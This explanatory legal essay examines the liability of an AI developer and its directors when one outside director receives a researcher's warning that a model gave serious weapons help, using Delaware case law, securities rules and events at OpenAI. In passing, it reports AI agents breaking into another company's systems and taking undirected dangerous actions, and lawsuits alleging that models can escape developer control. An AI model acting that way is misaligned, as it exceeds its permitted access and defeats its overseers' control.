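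A director who reads the email and then votes for release has arguably acted with conscious disregard. The case is weaker against a director who reads it and does nothing. The survivors would have to persuade a jury that the silence was despicable, and the company would reply that one of its seven directors cannot authorise or ratify anything on its behalf. A director who forwards the email and asks for a meeting has not shown conscious disregard, although the forwarded copy may prove what the chief executive knew. No reported California decision appears to have upheld punitive damages because of what a single outside director knew, so the question remains open.

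The best-known decisions concern executives or whole organisations. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a thirteen-year-old passenger had been severely burned when a Ford Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire. Witnesses testified that crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness and that the results had reached senior managers, including vice-presidents. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award under an older rule similar to subdivision (b).

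In *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), the same court went further and did not require proof that a particular officer or committee had acted with malice on a particular date, because the evidence implicated the organisation as a whole. The US Supreme Court later vacated the judgment over the size of the award. If other courts follow the reasoning in *Romo*, the email to the director would be further evidence about the organisation, even if the director did nothing malicious.

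A company with a serious safety programme has a good answer to such claims. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Superior Court* (2018), people who had lost property in a wildfire argued that the utility knew its programme for clearing trees near power lines was inadequate. The Court of Appeal rejected their claim for punitive damages because flaws in a real effort to reduce the risk did not amount to conscious disregard of it. An AI developer could make the same argument about its testing, but the argument would be weaker if the tests had found the danger and the company had released the model without fixing it.

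### Criminal liability

Section 387 of the California Penal Code, a criminal statute from 1990, applies to companies and individual managers with actual knowledge of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice. They have 15 days to inform the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees, both in writing, unless they remove the danger within that time. If there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm, they must give both notices immediately. A manager who knowingly fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years, and the company can be fined up to $1 million.

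The definitions largely determine whose knowledge counts. A manager must have management authority and significant responsibility in the business, including actual authority over the safety of the product or over research and testing. A head of safety clearly qualifies, but an outside director ordinarily does not, because a board seat gives no individual authority over testing. "Actual knowledge" means having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position, so a manager who sincerely disbelieves a clear test result still has actual knowledge. A product includes intangible goods and services, so whether a chatbot is a product matters less here than in the civil cases.

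Even so, a prosecutor would struggle to use section 387 against the company in the example. The product's normal or reasonably foreseeable use must create a substantial probability of death or serious harm. A small chance of an attack may not satisfy that test, however many people it could kill. The danger must also fall within the authority of an agency on the statute's list, which includes the federal regulators of medicines, cars and consumer products but no regulator of frontier AI. The section would therefore fit a driving system or an AI medical device better than a general-purpose model.

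A prosecutor could instead charge a general offence. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. That offence can rest on criminal negligence. A disregarded warning is strong evidence of such negligence, but prosecutors do not always have to prove actual knowledge.

Many federal offences require knowledge, which may be scattered among people who never spoke to one another. A tester may know what the model did, for example, while a lawyer knows that the company must report such results. Under the collective-knowledge theory, a jury can add these facts together and treat the company as knowing all of them. The theory's main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount.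 Federal law required the bank to report withdrawals of that size, and on 31 occasions it did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction and a fine of $1.24 million, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not benefit from doing so.

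Critics are more willing to combine employees' knowledge of facts than to treat the combination as proof of guilt. If three employees each know something harmless, none of them has a guilty mind, and combining what they know could make a company criminally liable for poor record-keeping. Hagemann and Grinstein (1997), in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, argued that later readers had made too much of the bank's case, which they saw as one of wilful blindness. The offence required a wilful failure to report, which the jury could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, so its employees' combined knowledge was not enough on its own to convict it. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false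 claims for payment.

The theory has survived in California, however. In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. In the prosecution that followed, Judge Thelton Henderson (2015) allowed the government to rely on employees' collective knowledge. He reasoned that if a company has a legal duty to prevent violations, its employees' combined knowledge can show that it wilfully disregarded the duty. An AI developer with statutory duties to assess and report dangers could face the same argument. The instruction in the bank's case concerned employees, though, so a prosecutor who wanted to count the outside director's email would first have to persuade the court to treat the director's knowledge like an employee's.

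### False statements to investors

Suppose a listed company tells investors that testing found no serious weapons risk. Investors who bought shares because of this statement could sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, the main federal rules against securities fraud. They must prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. Their complaint must also state facts that make scienter at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If the officer who wrote the statement honestly believed it, the investors must show that someone else had scienter, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts.

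In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the narrow view that a company's scienter depends on the state of mind of officials who made, ordered or approved the statement or supplied information for it. An outside director who had only read the researcher's email would not count. In *In re Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit in Ohio added any board member who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the false statement after publication. That test is unusually favourable to a plaintiff who can prove only what one director knew. If a director read the email, then saw the company's statement and said nothing, that director's state of mind could establish the company's scienter.

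Judge Richard Posner explained in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008) that investors suing a company may sometimes not need to name the person who knew its statement was false. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none, he wrote, a court could infer that someone senior knew the announcement was false. A company's claim that its model had passed every safety test might support the same inference if the model had failed them all, but would hardly do so if only one result were disputed.

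The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has left open how far it would accept such an inference, but it readily attributes a chief executive's state of mind to the company. *In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned a flaw that had exposed private data on Google's social network. Google's chief executive had allegedly read an internal memo about the flaw, and Alphabet, the parent company, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The court inferred that he had told Alphabet's chief executive and let that part of the claim proceed. It also held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. An AI company may therefore mislead investors if it warns only that its models "could" assist with weapons when its staff have watched one do so.

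Anthropic recently prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its registration statement, which describes the company to prospective buyers, contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures and mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for an important falsehood in its registration statement even if nobody there knew it was false. The directors are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. An outside director who received the researcher's email and never followed it up would find that hard to show.

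### The lawsuit of November 2026

A company can reduce its exposure to investor claims by describing its risks candidly, but other plaintiffs can use the same descriptions as evidence of what it knew. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofit groups, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own descriptions of risk as evidence of what they knew.

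California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful business practices, so plaintiffs can base a claim on the violation of another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call this conduct a public nuisance and a violation of California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. They also cite a state law that prevents developers from defending themselves by saying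 that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A private plaintiff under section 17200 must have lost money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so their argument is plausible, though the defendants will presumably contest the facts.

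The groups want two court orders, described in EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each developer from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The other would bar the developers from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The groups do not ask for damages, which section 17200 does not provide.

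The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no formal response from any defendant and no ruling as of 13 November. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after the plaintiff serves the complaint, so the lack of an early response means little. Florida has asked a judge for a related order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the Hindustan Times describes that motion as pending.

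The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of the evidence for this allegation is public. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs also cite a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told the federal securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

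Plaintiffs and prosecutors can prove statements like these without a leaked email. Because Altman and Amodei are chief executives, few of the disputes about imputation arise.

It is less clear what the statements prove about a particular product. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, long before ChatGPT existed, and Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole. OpenAI's comments on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, are better evidence because they concern its own systems. According to Athrappully, the company wrote that without adequate controls such agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Oregon's attorney general uses a similarly specific statement in a 17 November suit over harm to children. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*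 (2026) reports that the state quotes Altman as saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much and describing young people who tell it everything before making a decision.

The nonprofits may not have to prove knowledge for every part of their claim, because a business practice can be unlawful under section 17200 even if the company did not know it was breaking the law. Knowledge matters more to the public nuisance allegation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard, and it accepted circumstantial evidence of what they had known decades earlier. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the nonprofits' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, accuses the developers of "knowingly developing and deploying" systems that pose catastrophic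 risk.

The developers can reply that an executive who warns the public and asks for regulation is not hiding or ignoring the danger. Despite the lawsuit, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for stricter rules on 30 November and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Those pauses would help rebut a charge of conscious disregard, at least for the models the companies held back.

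The survivors in the example would be able to use public warnings to prove the officer's knowledge, which section 3294(b) requires, but only knowledge of danger in general. They would still want the researcher's test result and a record of everyone who received it to show that the company consciously released this model despite this particular danger.

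## What a director who has been warned must do and can do alone

The outside director's name would be on that record. Lawyers in a later case would ask when the director opened the email, whom the director told and how the director voted. No Delaware statute lists what a warned director must do, so those obligations come from the general duties of care and loyalty and from court decisions about people who withheld information from the board.

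### Taking the warning seriously

An outside director of a well-known AI company probably receives many alarming messages, and no court would expect the director to investigate each one fully. This message deserves more attention because the sender tests models for a living and reports a specific result. A careful director would read it to the end, ask whether anyone has repeated the test, and find out when the company plans to release the model.

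A director who does this and still reaches the wrong conclusion is fairly safe from liability. If the head of safety replies that the test was faulty, section 141(e) protects a director who believes the answer in good faith. That protection is weaker if the researcher wrote to the director because the head of safety was hiding the result. A director who carelessly takes the email for a hoax may have breached the duty of care, but an exculpation provision would usually rule out damages. But if the director suspects that the warning is true and decides not to find out, a court could treat that as bad faith.

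### Telling the other directors

The leading case on silence in the boardroom is *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989). In 1988 Robert Maxwell and the investment firm KKR were bidding for the publisher Macmillan, whose chief executive, Evans, favoured KKR. Someone on Macmillan's side told KKR by telephone that Maxwell had bid $89 a share in cash. Evans and another executive, Reilly, knew about the call, but neither mentioned it when the board met to consider the bids. The Delaware Supreme Court called their silence "a fraud upon the board". It reasoned that directors who rely on officers' reports assume those reports are complete, so a board's decision loses its usual protection if someone who stood to gain deceived the board.

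The same court returned to the subject in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020). John Haley, the chief executive and chairman of the consultancy Towers Watson, had negotiated a merger with Willis, an insurance broker. Before the shareholders voted, a large investor in Willis showed him a pay plan that could bring him more than $140 million over three years at the merged company, compared with a maximum of about $24 million for his last three years at Towers. Shareholders alleged that he never told his board about the plan, even when he went back to renegotiate the price.

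The trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because the directors already knew that Haley would run a larger company and earn more, and partly because the plan was only a proposal. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one, as Morris James notes. Justice Valihura wrote that a fact is material between directors if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making a careful decision. She accepted that the plan was not binding, but held that Haley still had to disclose that his conflict of interest might have deepened. She assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and did not find that Haley had put himself first.

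An AI company's lawyers would probably defend a silent director with the same two arguments, that the board already knew advanced models might help with weapons and that a single unrepeated test proved nothing. Valihura's answers apply well here. Knowing about the risk in general is very different from learning that this model gave serious help last week, and a result can matter to a vote before anyone has confirmed it.

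The cases also carry over less easily because Evans and Haley had something to gain from their silence, and the director in the example does not. Both sides in *Haley* agreed that the shareholders had to show that the director had a material personal interest in the deal, that he hid it from the board, and that a reasonable board member would have thought it significant. Courts use that test to decide whether to stop deferring to a board's decision. A shareholder could not meet its first requirement against a director with no personal interest.

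The duty behind the test seems to be wider. Valihura wrote that directors must inform themselves before they decide, and cannot do so if their colleagues withhold material information. She also repeated an earlier statement that directors have an "unremitting obligation" to be candid with one another. Her reasoning does not depend on the sale of a company, and a board needs accurate information about a dangerous model at least as much as about a merger. But Morris James says few cases address what directors must tell each other, and no Delaware court appears to have held a disinterested director liable merely for failing to pass on a safety warning.

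The likely consequences therefore depend on why the director kept quiet. Forgetting to mention the email would only be careless, but a director who deliberately lets colleagues approve the release in ignorance, perhaps to avoid delaying a share sale, has consciously disregarded a known duty. Abstaining without explanation would not help much, because the other six would still vote without the test result.

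The board may also never vote on whether to release a model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a safety committee can stop it. According to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed for the article, Anthropic's prospectus contains no explicit requirement that management leave such decisions to the board. If management decides, a warned director who stays silent is not misleading anyone who is about to vote, so *Macmillan* and *Haley* help a shareholder less. The director's duty to speak would then rest mainly on the duty of oversight, because the board cannot respond to a danger that only one director has heard of.

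### Why one director may be liable and the others not

Suppose the director says nothing and all seven members vote to release the model. The other six relied on a safety report that omitted the researcher's result, and they can argue under section 141(e) that they had no reason to doubt it. The director cannot honestly make that argument, having read the email before the vote.

Delaware courts would judge the seven directors separately. In *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that a shareholder seeking damages from an outside director protected by an exculpatory charter provision must state a claim of disloyalty or bad faith against that particular director. Alleging that the board approved an unfair deal isn't enough.

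*In re Emerging Communications* (2004) shows that an outside director can be liable when most of the others are not. Jeffrey Prosser, who controlled a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands, bought out the other shareholders at $10.25 a share. The Court of Chancery valued the shares at $38.05 and held Salvatore Muoio, an outside director, liable. He was a professional investor who knew the industry, and the court found that he had at least strong reasons to believe the price was unfair. An outside director with a doctorate in virology might be in a similar position after reading the researcher's email, because that director could not easily claim to have missed its importance.

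In *Haley*, the trial court had also dismissed claims against the other Towers directors, and the shareholders did not appeal that part of the ruling, so only the claims against Haley, the investor and the investor's chief went ahead. But *Three Opinions on Fraud on the Board* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2021) explains that a claim over the sale of a company can proceed if a single conflicted fiduciary deceived the entire board, even if the shareholders cannot accuse a majority of the directors of disloyalty or bad faith.

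A director who stays silent after a warning may also have to pay personally, because Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute generally lets a company reimburse directors for the cost of a lawsuit only if they acted in good faith.

Once the email has arrived, the recipient's safest course is to forward it to the other six directors, even though the legal effect of notice may look like a reason to avoid bad news. The others then know what the recipient knows, and the recipient has evidence of having acted properly.

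### What a director can do alone

A director who doubts the official account may inspect the company's books and records under section 220(d) of the Delaware statute, for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Checking whether a safety report left out a test is plainly a proper purpose. The director should ask for specific documents, such as the test log, the version of the model tested and the memo recommending release.

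Vice Chancellor Laster held in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) that a company normally cannot cite confidentiality to stop a director from seeing legal advice given to the board during the director's term. He recognised three exceptions: the director agreed to a restriction in advance, the board openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer expect to share its lawyers. A director who immediately threatens to sue could therefore lose access to some of the most useful documents.

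California's statute gives directors broader inspection rights. Section 1602 of its Corporations Code grants an "absolute right" to inspect all records and the company's physical property, which for an AI developer would include its data centres. By its terms, the section also covers companies incorporated in other states with head offices in California. However, Laster ruled in *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020) that a shareholder of a Delaware company based in San Francisco could not use California's inspection rules, because inspection is an internal affair. A Delaware judge would probably rule the same way on directors.

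Under section 90(3) of the German Aktiengesetz, any member of the supervisory board can demand a report from the management board, but the report goes to the whole supervisory board, so one member's request can get the information to every member.

The director will also want a meeting. Delaware's statute does not specify who may call one, so this depends on the by-laws, which often give the power to the chairman, the chief executive or a minimum number of directors. Under California's default rule for its own companies, any two directors can call a meeting. Under a similar by-law, the warned director needs the support of only one other director. Any director of an English company with the standard model articles can call a meeting. In Germany, a single supervisory board member can require the chairman to call one within two weeks, and can call it personally if the chairman refuses.

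Without such a power, the director can write to the chairman and ask for a place on the agenda. If the chairman refuses, the director can still raise the email at a regular board meeting, because Delaware law does not require an agenda for one unless the by-laws do. The main American stock exchanges also require the outside directors of listed companies to meet regularly without management, and those meetings are a good place to discuss a warning about the chief executive.

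If the board still favours the release after hearing the warning, the director can vote against it and ask the secretary to record the dissent. Section 174 of the Delaware statute makes a recorded dissent a defence for directors when a company pays an unlawful dividend. No equivalent provision covers a dangerous product, but Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for a decision they opposed. The minutes should record the reason as well as the vote, since a bare "no" does not prove that anyone told the board about the test.

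A director may consult a lawyer at any point. The company's general counsel is often the obvious person to approach, and professional rules may require the general counsel to report a serious breach of the law to the board. But the general counsel acts for the company, so a director who fears personal liability needs a separate lawyer, and may have to pay for one unless the board agrees to cover the cost.

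### What a director cannot do alone

One director cannot act for the board, so none of these powers lets an outside director halt a training run, hire outside evaluators at the company's expense or promise a customer that the company will wait. If the director ordered engineers to stop, they might choose to pause while they checked with their managers, but they would have no duty to obey.

A director normally cannot sue on the company's behalf either. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit, leaving such suits to shareholders. New York's company statute, however, allows directors to sue other directors and officers for misconduct. A director of a Delaware company who owns shares may be able to sue as a shareholder, but would face the same procedural obstacles as any other shareholder.

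Confidentiality limits what the director can say outside the company. Delaware courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty, so giving the test result to a journalist could be a breach even if the director's motives were good. The director may discuss the result with fellow directors and, in confidence, with a personal lawyer. Reporting to a government agency is riskier for a director than for the researcher, because whistleblower protections mostly cover employees. A director should take legal advice before reporting, unless a statute already requires the report.

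The researcher may have asked the director not to reveal who sent the email. The director can often respect that by reporting the result without the name, although colleagues may guess it if only three people run such tests. A promise to hide the result itself from the board would be much harder to reconcile with the director's duties. The director should also leave the model's instructions for making the weapon out of the report. The board needs to know that the model gave serious help, and a summary is enough for that.

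### Why resigning may not be enough

Directors of Delaware companies can resign at any time by giving notice in writing or electronically. But Chancellor Strine said in *In re Puda Coal* (2013) that resigning is not always the honourable or safe course, though a director who feels ignored may see it that way.

Puda Coal was a Delaware company that operated in China. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can You Resign from the Board of a Troubled Company* (2013) explains that the company's independent directors failed to notice a theft of company assets for 18 months, until an outsider told them. They were a majority of the board and tried to pursue a lawsuit, but they were obstructed and resigned, leaving the chief executive, whom they suspected, in control. Strine refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims against them. He said that "there are some circumstances in which running away does not immunize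 you" (quoted by the law firm Seyfarth), and that leaving could itself be a breach of duty.

These remarks call for some caution because Strine made them at a hearing rather than in a written opinion. Lawyers can cite rulings made this way in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *Delaware Chancery Court* (2013). But Hunton's *No Dummy Directors* points out that such rulings usually lack full analysis, and that Strine had complained that people were putting "too much stock" in them. Clifford Chance's *A Failure to Monitor* (2013) reads the case narrowly, to mean that directors are generally free to leave, but perhaps not where their departure will foreseeably harm the company.

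The Puda directors were also unusual in that they formed a majority. They could have made the company sue the man they suspected, and they gave up that power when they resigned. One outside director out of seven has no such power. But if that director is the only one who has read the email and resigns without telling the others about it, a court could reasonably find the same fault. Resigning also does nothing about a breach the director has already committed, for example by voting for the release.

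A resignation is much easier to defend if the director sends every other director a letter setting out the danger. At a listed company, the letter may also become public. Federal securities rules require the company to disclose that a director resigned over a disagreement about its operations or policies, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement, and to file any letter the director wrote about it. The company normally has four business days to do this. A director can raise the prospect of that filing as a last argument for a meeting. The letter should leave out details that would help an attacker.

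### Whether to tell one director or all of them

The researcher had reasons for writing to only one director. A trusted director may read the message more carefully than seven strangers would, ask sensible questions and present the result with more authority than a junior employee could. Writing to one person also reduces the risk of a leak. If the researcher is accusing the chief executive, who often sits on the board, an email to all the directors would reach the chief executive too.

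When only one director is warned, the response depends entirely on that person, who may be ill, conflicted or unconvinced. Even a conscientious director needs time to persuade others, and the model may go on sale in the meantime. The company can later argue that one outside director's knowledge was not its own, and the other directors can truthfully say that nobody told them.

An email to every director makes those denials much harder. Each of the seven would have to explain what they did next, although notifying them separately is not quite the same as notifying an assembled board. The email also reaches enough people to call a meeting and win a vote. Besides the risk of a leak, each director may assume that another is dealing with it, and some will forward it to management and then forget it. A message that names one director to take charge and asks for a reply by a certain date reduces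 the risk of inaction.

If the warning is about a product, it seems better to tell the whole board and the head of safety at the same time. If it is about the chief executive, the researcher could write to all the outside directors and leave out the executives. Writing to just one director makes most sense to get advice before the formal warning, if the release is not imminent. Someone besides that director should read the message soon afterward.

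### Sutskever's memos to OpenAI's independent directors

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's six-member board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were both directors and executives. Sutskever wrote only to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which a reader posted on the forum LessWrong, he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo saying that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against each other. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. The independent directors had already discussed the subject with him, and he thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him for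 supporting screenshots.

He left Altman out because he believed that if Altman found out about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. Lawyers still had copies, but a director who receives a warning in that form should ask for a permanent copy. Without it, the sender may be unable to prove what the director knew, and the director may be unable to prove that the warning was vague.

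Sutskever's choice of recipients made sense because he and the three independent directors held four of the board's six votes. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Keeping the plan from Altman was not necessarily unlawful. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Klaassen v. Allegro* that directors need not warn a chief executive that they plan to remove him at a regular meeting, although they may not trick him into attending. No court has decided whether OpenAI's directors followed that rule.

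Other senior staff spoke to directors. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But in March 2024 Murati had told OpenAI's staff that she never approached the board about Altman, and only answered when individual directors asked for her views, with criticism she had already given Altman.

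Fortune (2026) reports that Toner, in video testimony for the trial, traced the decision to Sutskever's first approach to her. She said there was no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* recounts that when Altman was asked in court whether he was honest, he first answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes.

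At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, attacked the quality of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about an executive's opinion of the DSB, the board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. He conceded that he had not spoken to that executive and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He had also repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking them. He had relied on Murati for all of this and believed her. Asked whether that was a mistake, he said that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

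A board can act on information that would not persuade a court, but directors who check a warning first are more likely to be right and better able to defend their decision. Sutskever suggested in his memo that the board speak to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Altman's removal and the review

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Fortune reports that Sutskever had by then signed a letter asking for Altman's return, and later said he regretted his part in the affair.

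Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and concluded that worries about product safety, security, the speed of development or the company's finances had not caused it. They found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner and McCauley replied that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, and that they had told the investigators so.

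Safety is harder to separate from trust than the summary implies, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information about dangerous models has a safety problem if it can't believe him. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But that was a judgement about Altman's management, and the published evidence does not show that Sutskever's memo warned of an immediate catastrophe like the one in the researcher's email.

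No court has accepted or rejected the sworn testimony in Musk's case about Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims without deciding who was right, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business, not what its directors owed each other. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) adds that an antitrust question remained open. Musk said he would appeal, but the appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes two months later is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

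### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience is closer to the researcher's, because he was an employee without a board seat. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later.

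Aschenbrenner says that the directors then pressed management about security, and that management was angry with him for going to them. The personnel department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers, but he says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was common. He also says the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

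OpenAI disputes this. It told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined the company. That conflicts with his account, which places the incident after a memo he wrote as an employee. Neither account has been tested at trial.

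If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the directors who received his memo did much of what the law requires by questioning management. Individually, they had no authority to cancel the disciplinary warning he received. But a director who hears that the company has punished an employee for writing to the board needs to tell the other directors that too, since staff who expect punishment are less likely to warn the board in future.

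## The board's duty to monitor and respond to warnings

If the outside director forwards the researcher's email to all six colleagues, the whole board has to deal with the warning. Otherwise, the other six may still have to explain why the company had no better way of getting such a result to them. Shareholders bring both kinds of claim under the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system and not to consciously ignore red flags. A red flag is a warning so plain that doing nothing about it suggests bad faith.

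### Caremark and Stone

The duty is also called the Caremark duty, after Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after the federal government accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for not preventing this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the company promises of closer supervision but no money, because he thought the claim was weak. He wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Vice Chancellor Will (2026) repeated that line in *Marchner v. Riley* when she dismissed a suit against the directors of B. Riley, an investment bank.

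The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The court held that shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up but "consciously failed" to use it to monitor the company. AmSouth's board had compliance staff who reported to it regularly, so the suit failed despite the employees' lapses.

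Both claims require bad faith, so the directors must have known they were not doing their job. A company with thousands of employees will sometimes break the law, and a judge looking back can nearly always think of a check that would have prevented it. If the lack of such a check were enough for liability, directors would in effect be insuring the company against lawbreaking by its staff. Allen thought that a demanding test was probably good for shareholders because it made capable people more willing to join boards.

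Because a breach of this duty requires bad faith, an exculpation provision does not protect a director who commits one. In *Stone*, the court placed oversight within the duty of loyalty. A director who consciously disregards the need for oversight therefore "cannot hide behind an exculpatory charter provision", as Patrick Meson, a company lawyer, writes on The D&O Diary. The provision still protects a board whose reporting system was merely clumsy, because that shows only carelessness.

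### Boards with no system for hearing bad news

Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people, and the recall nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors.

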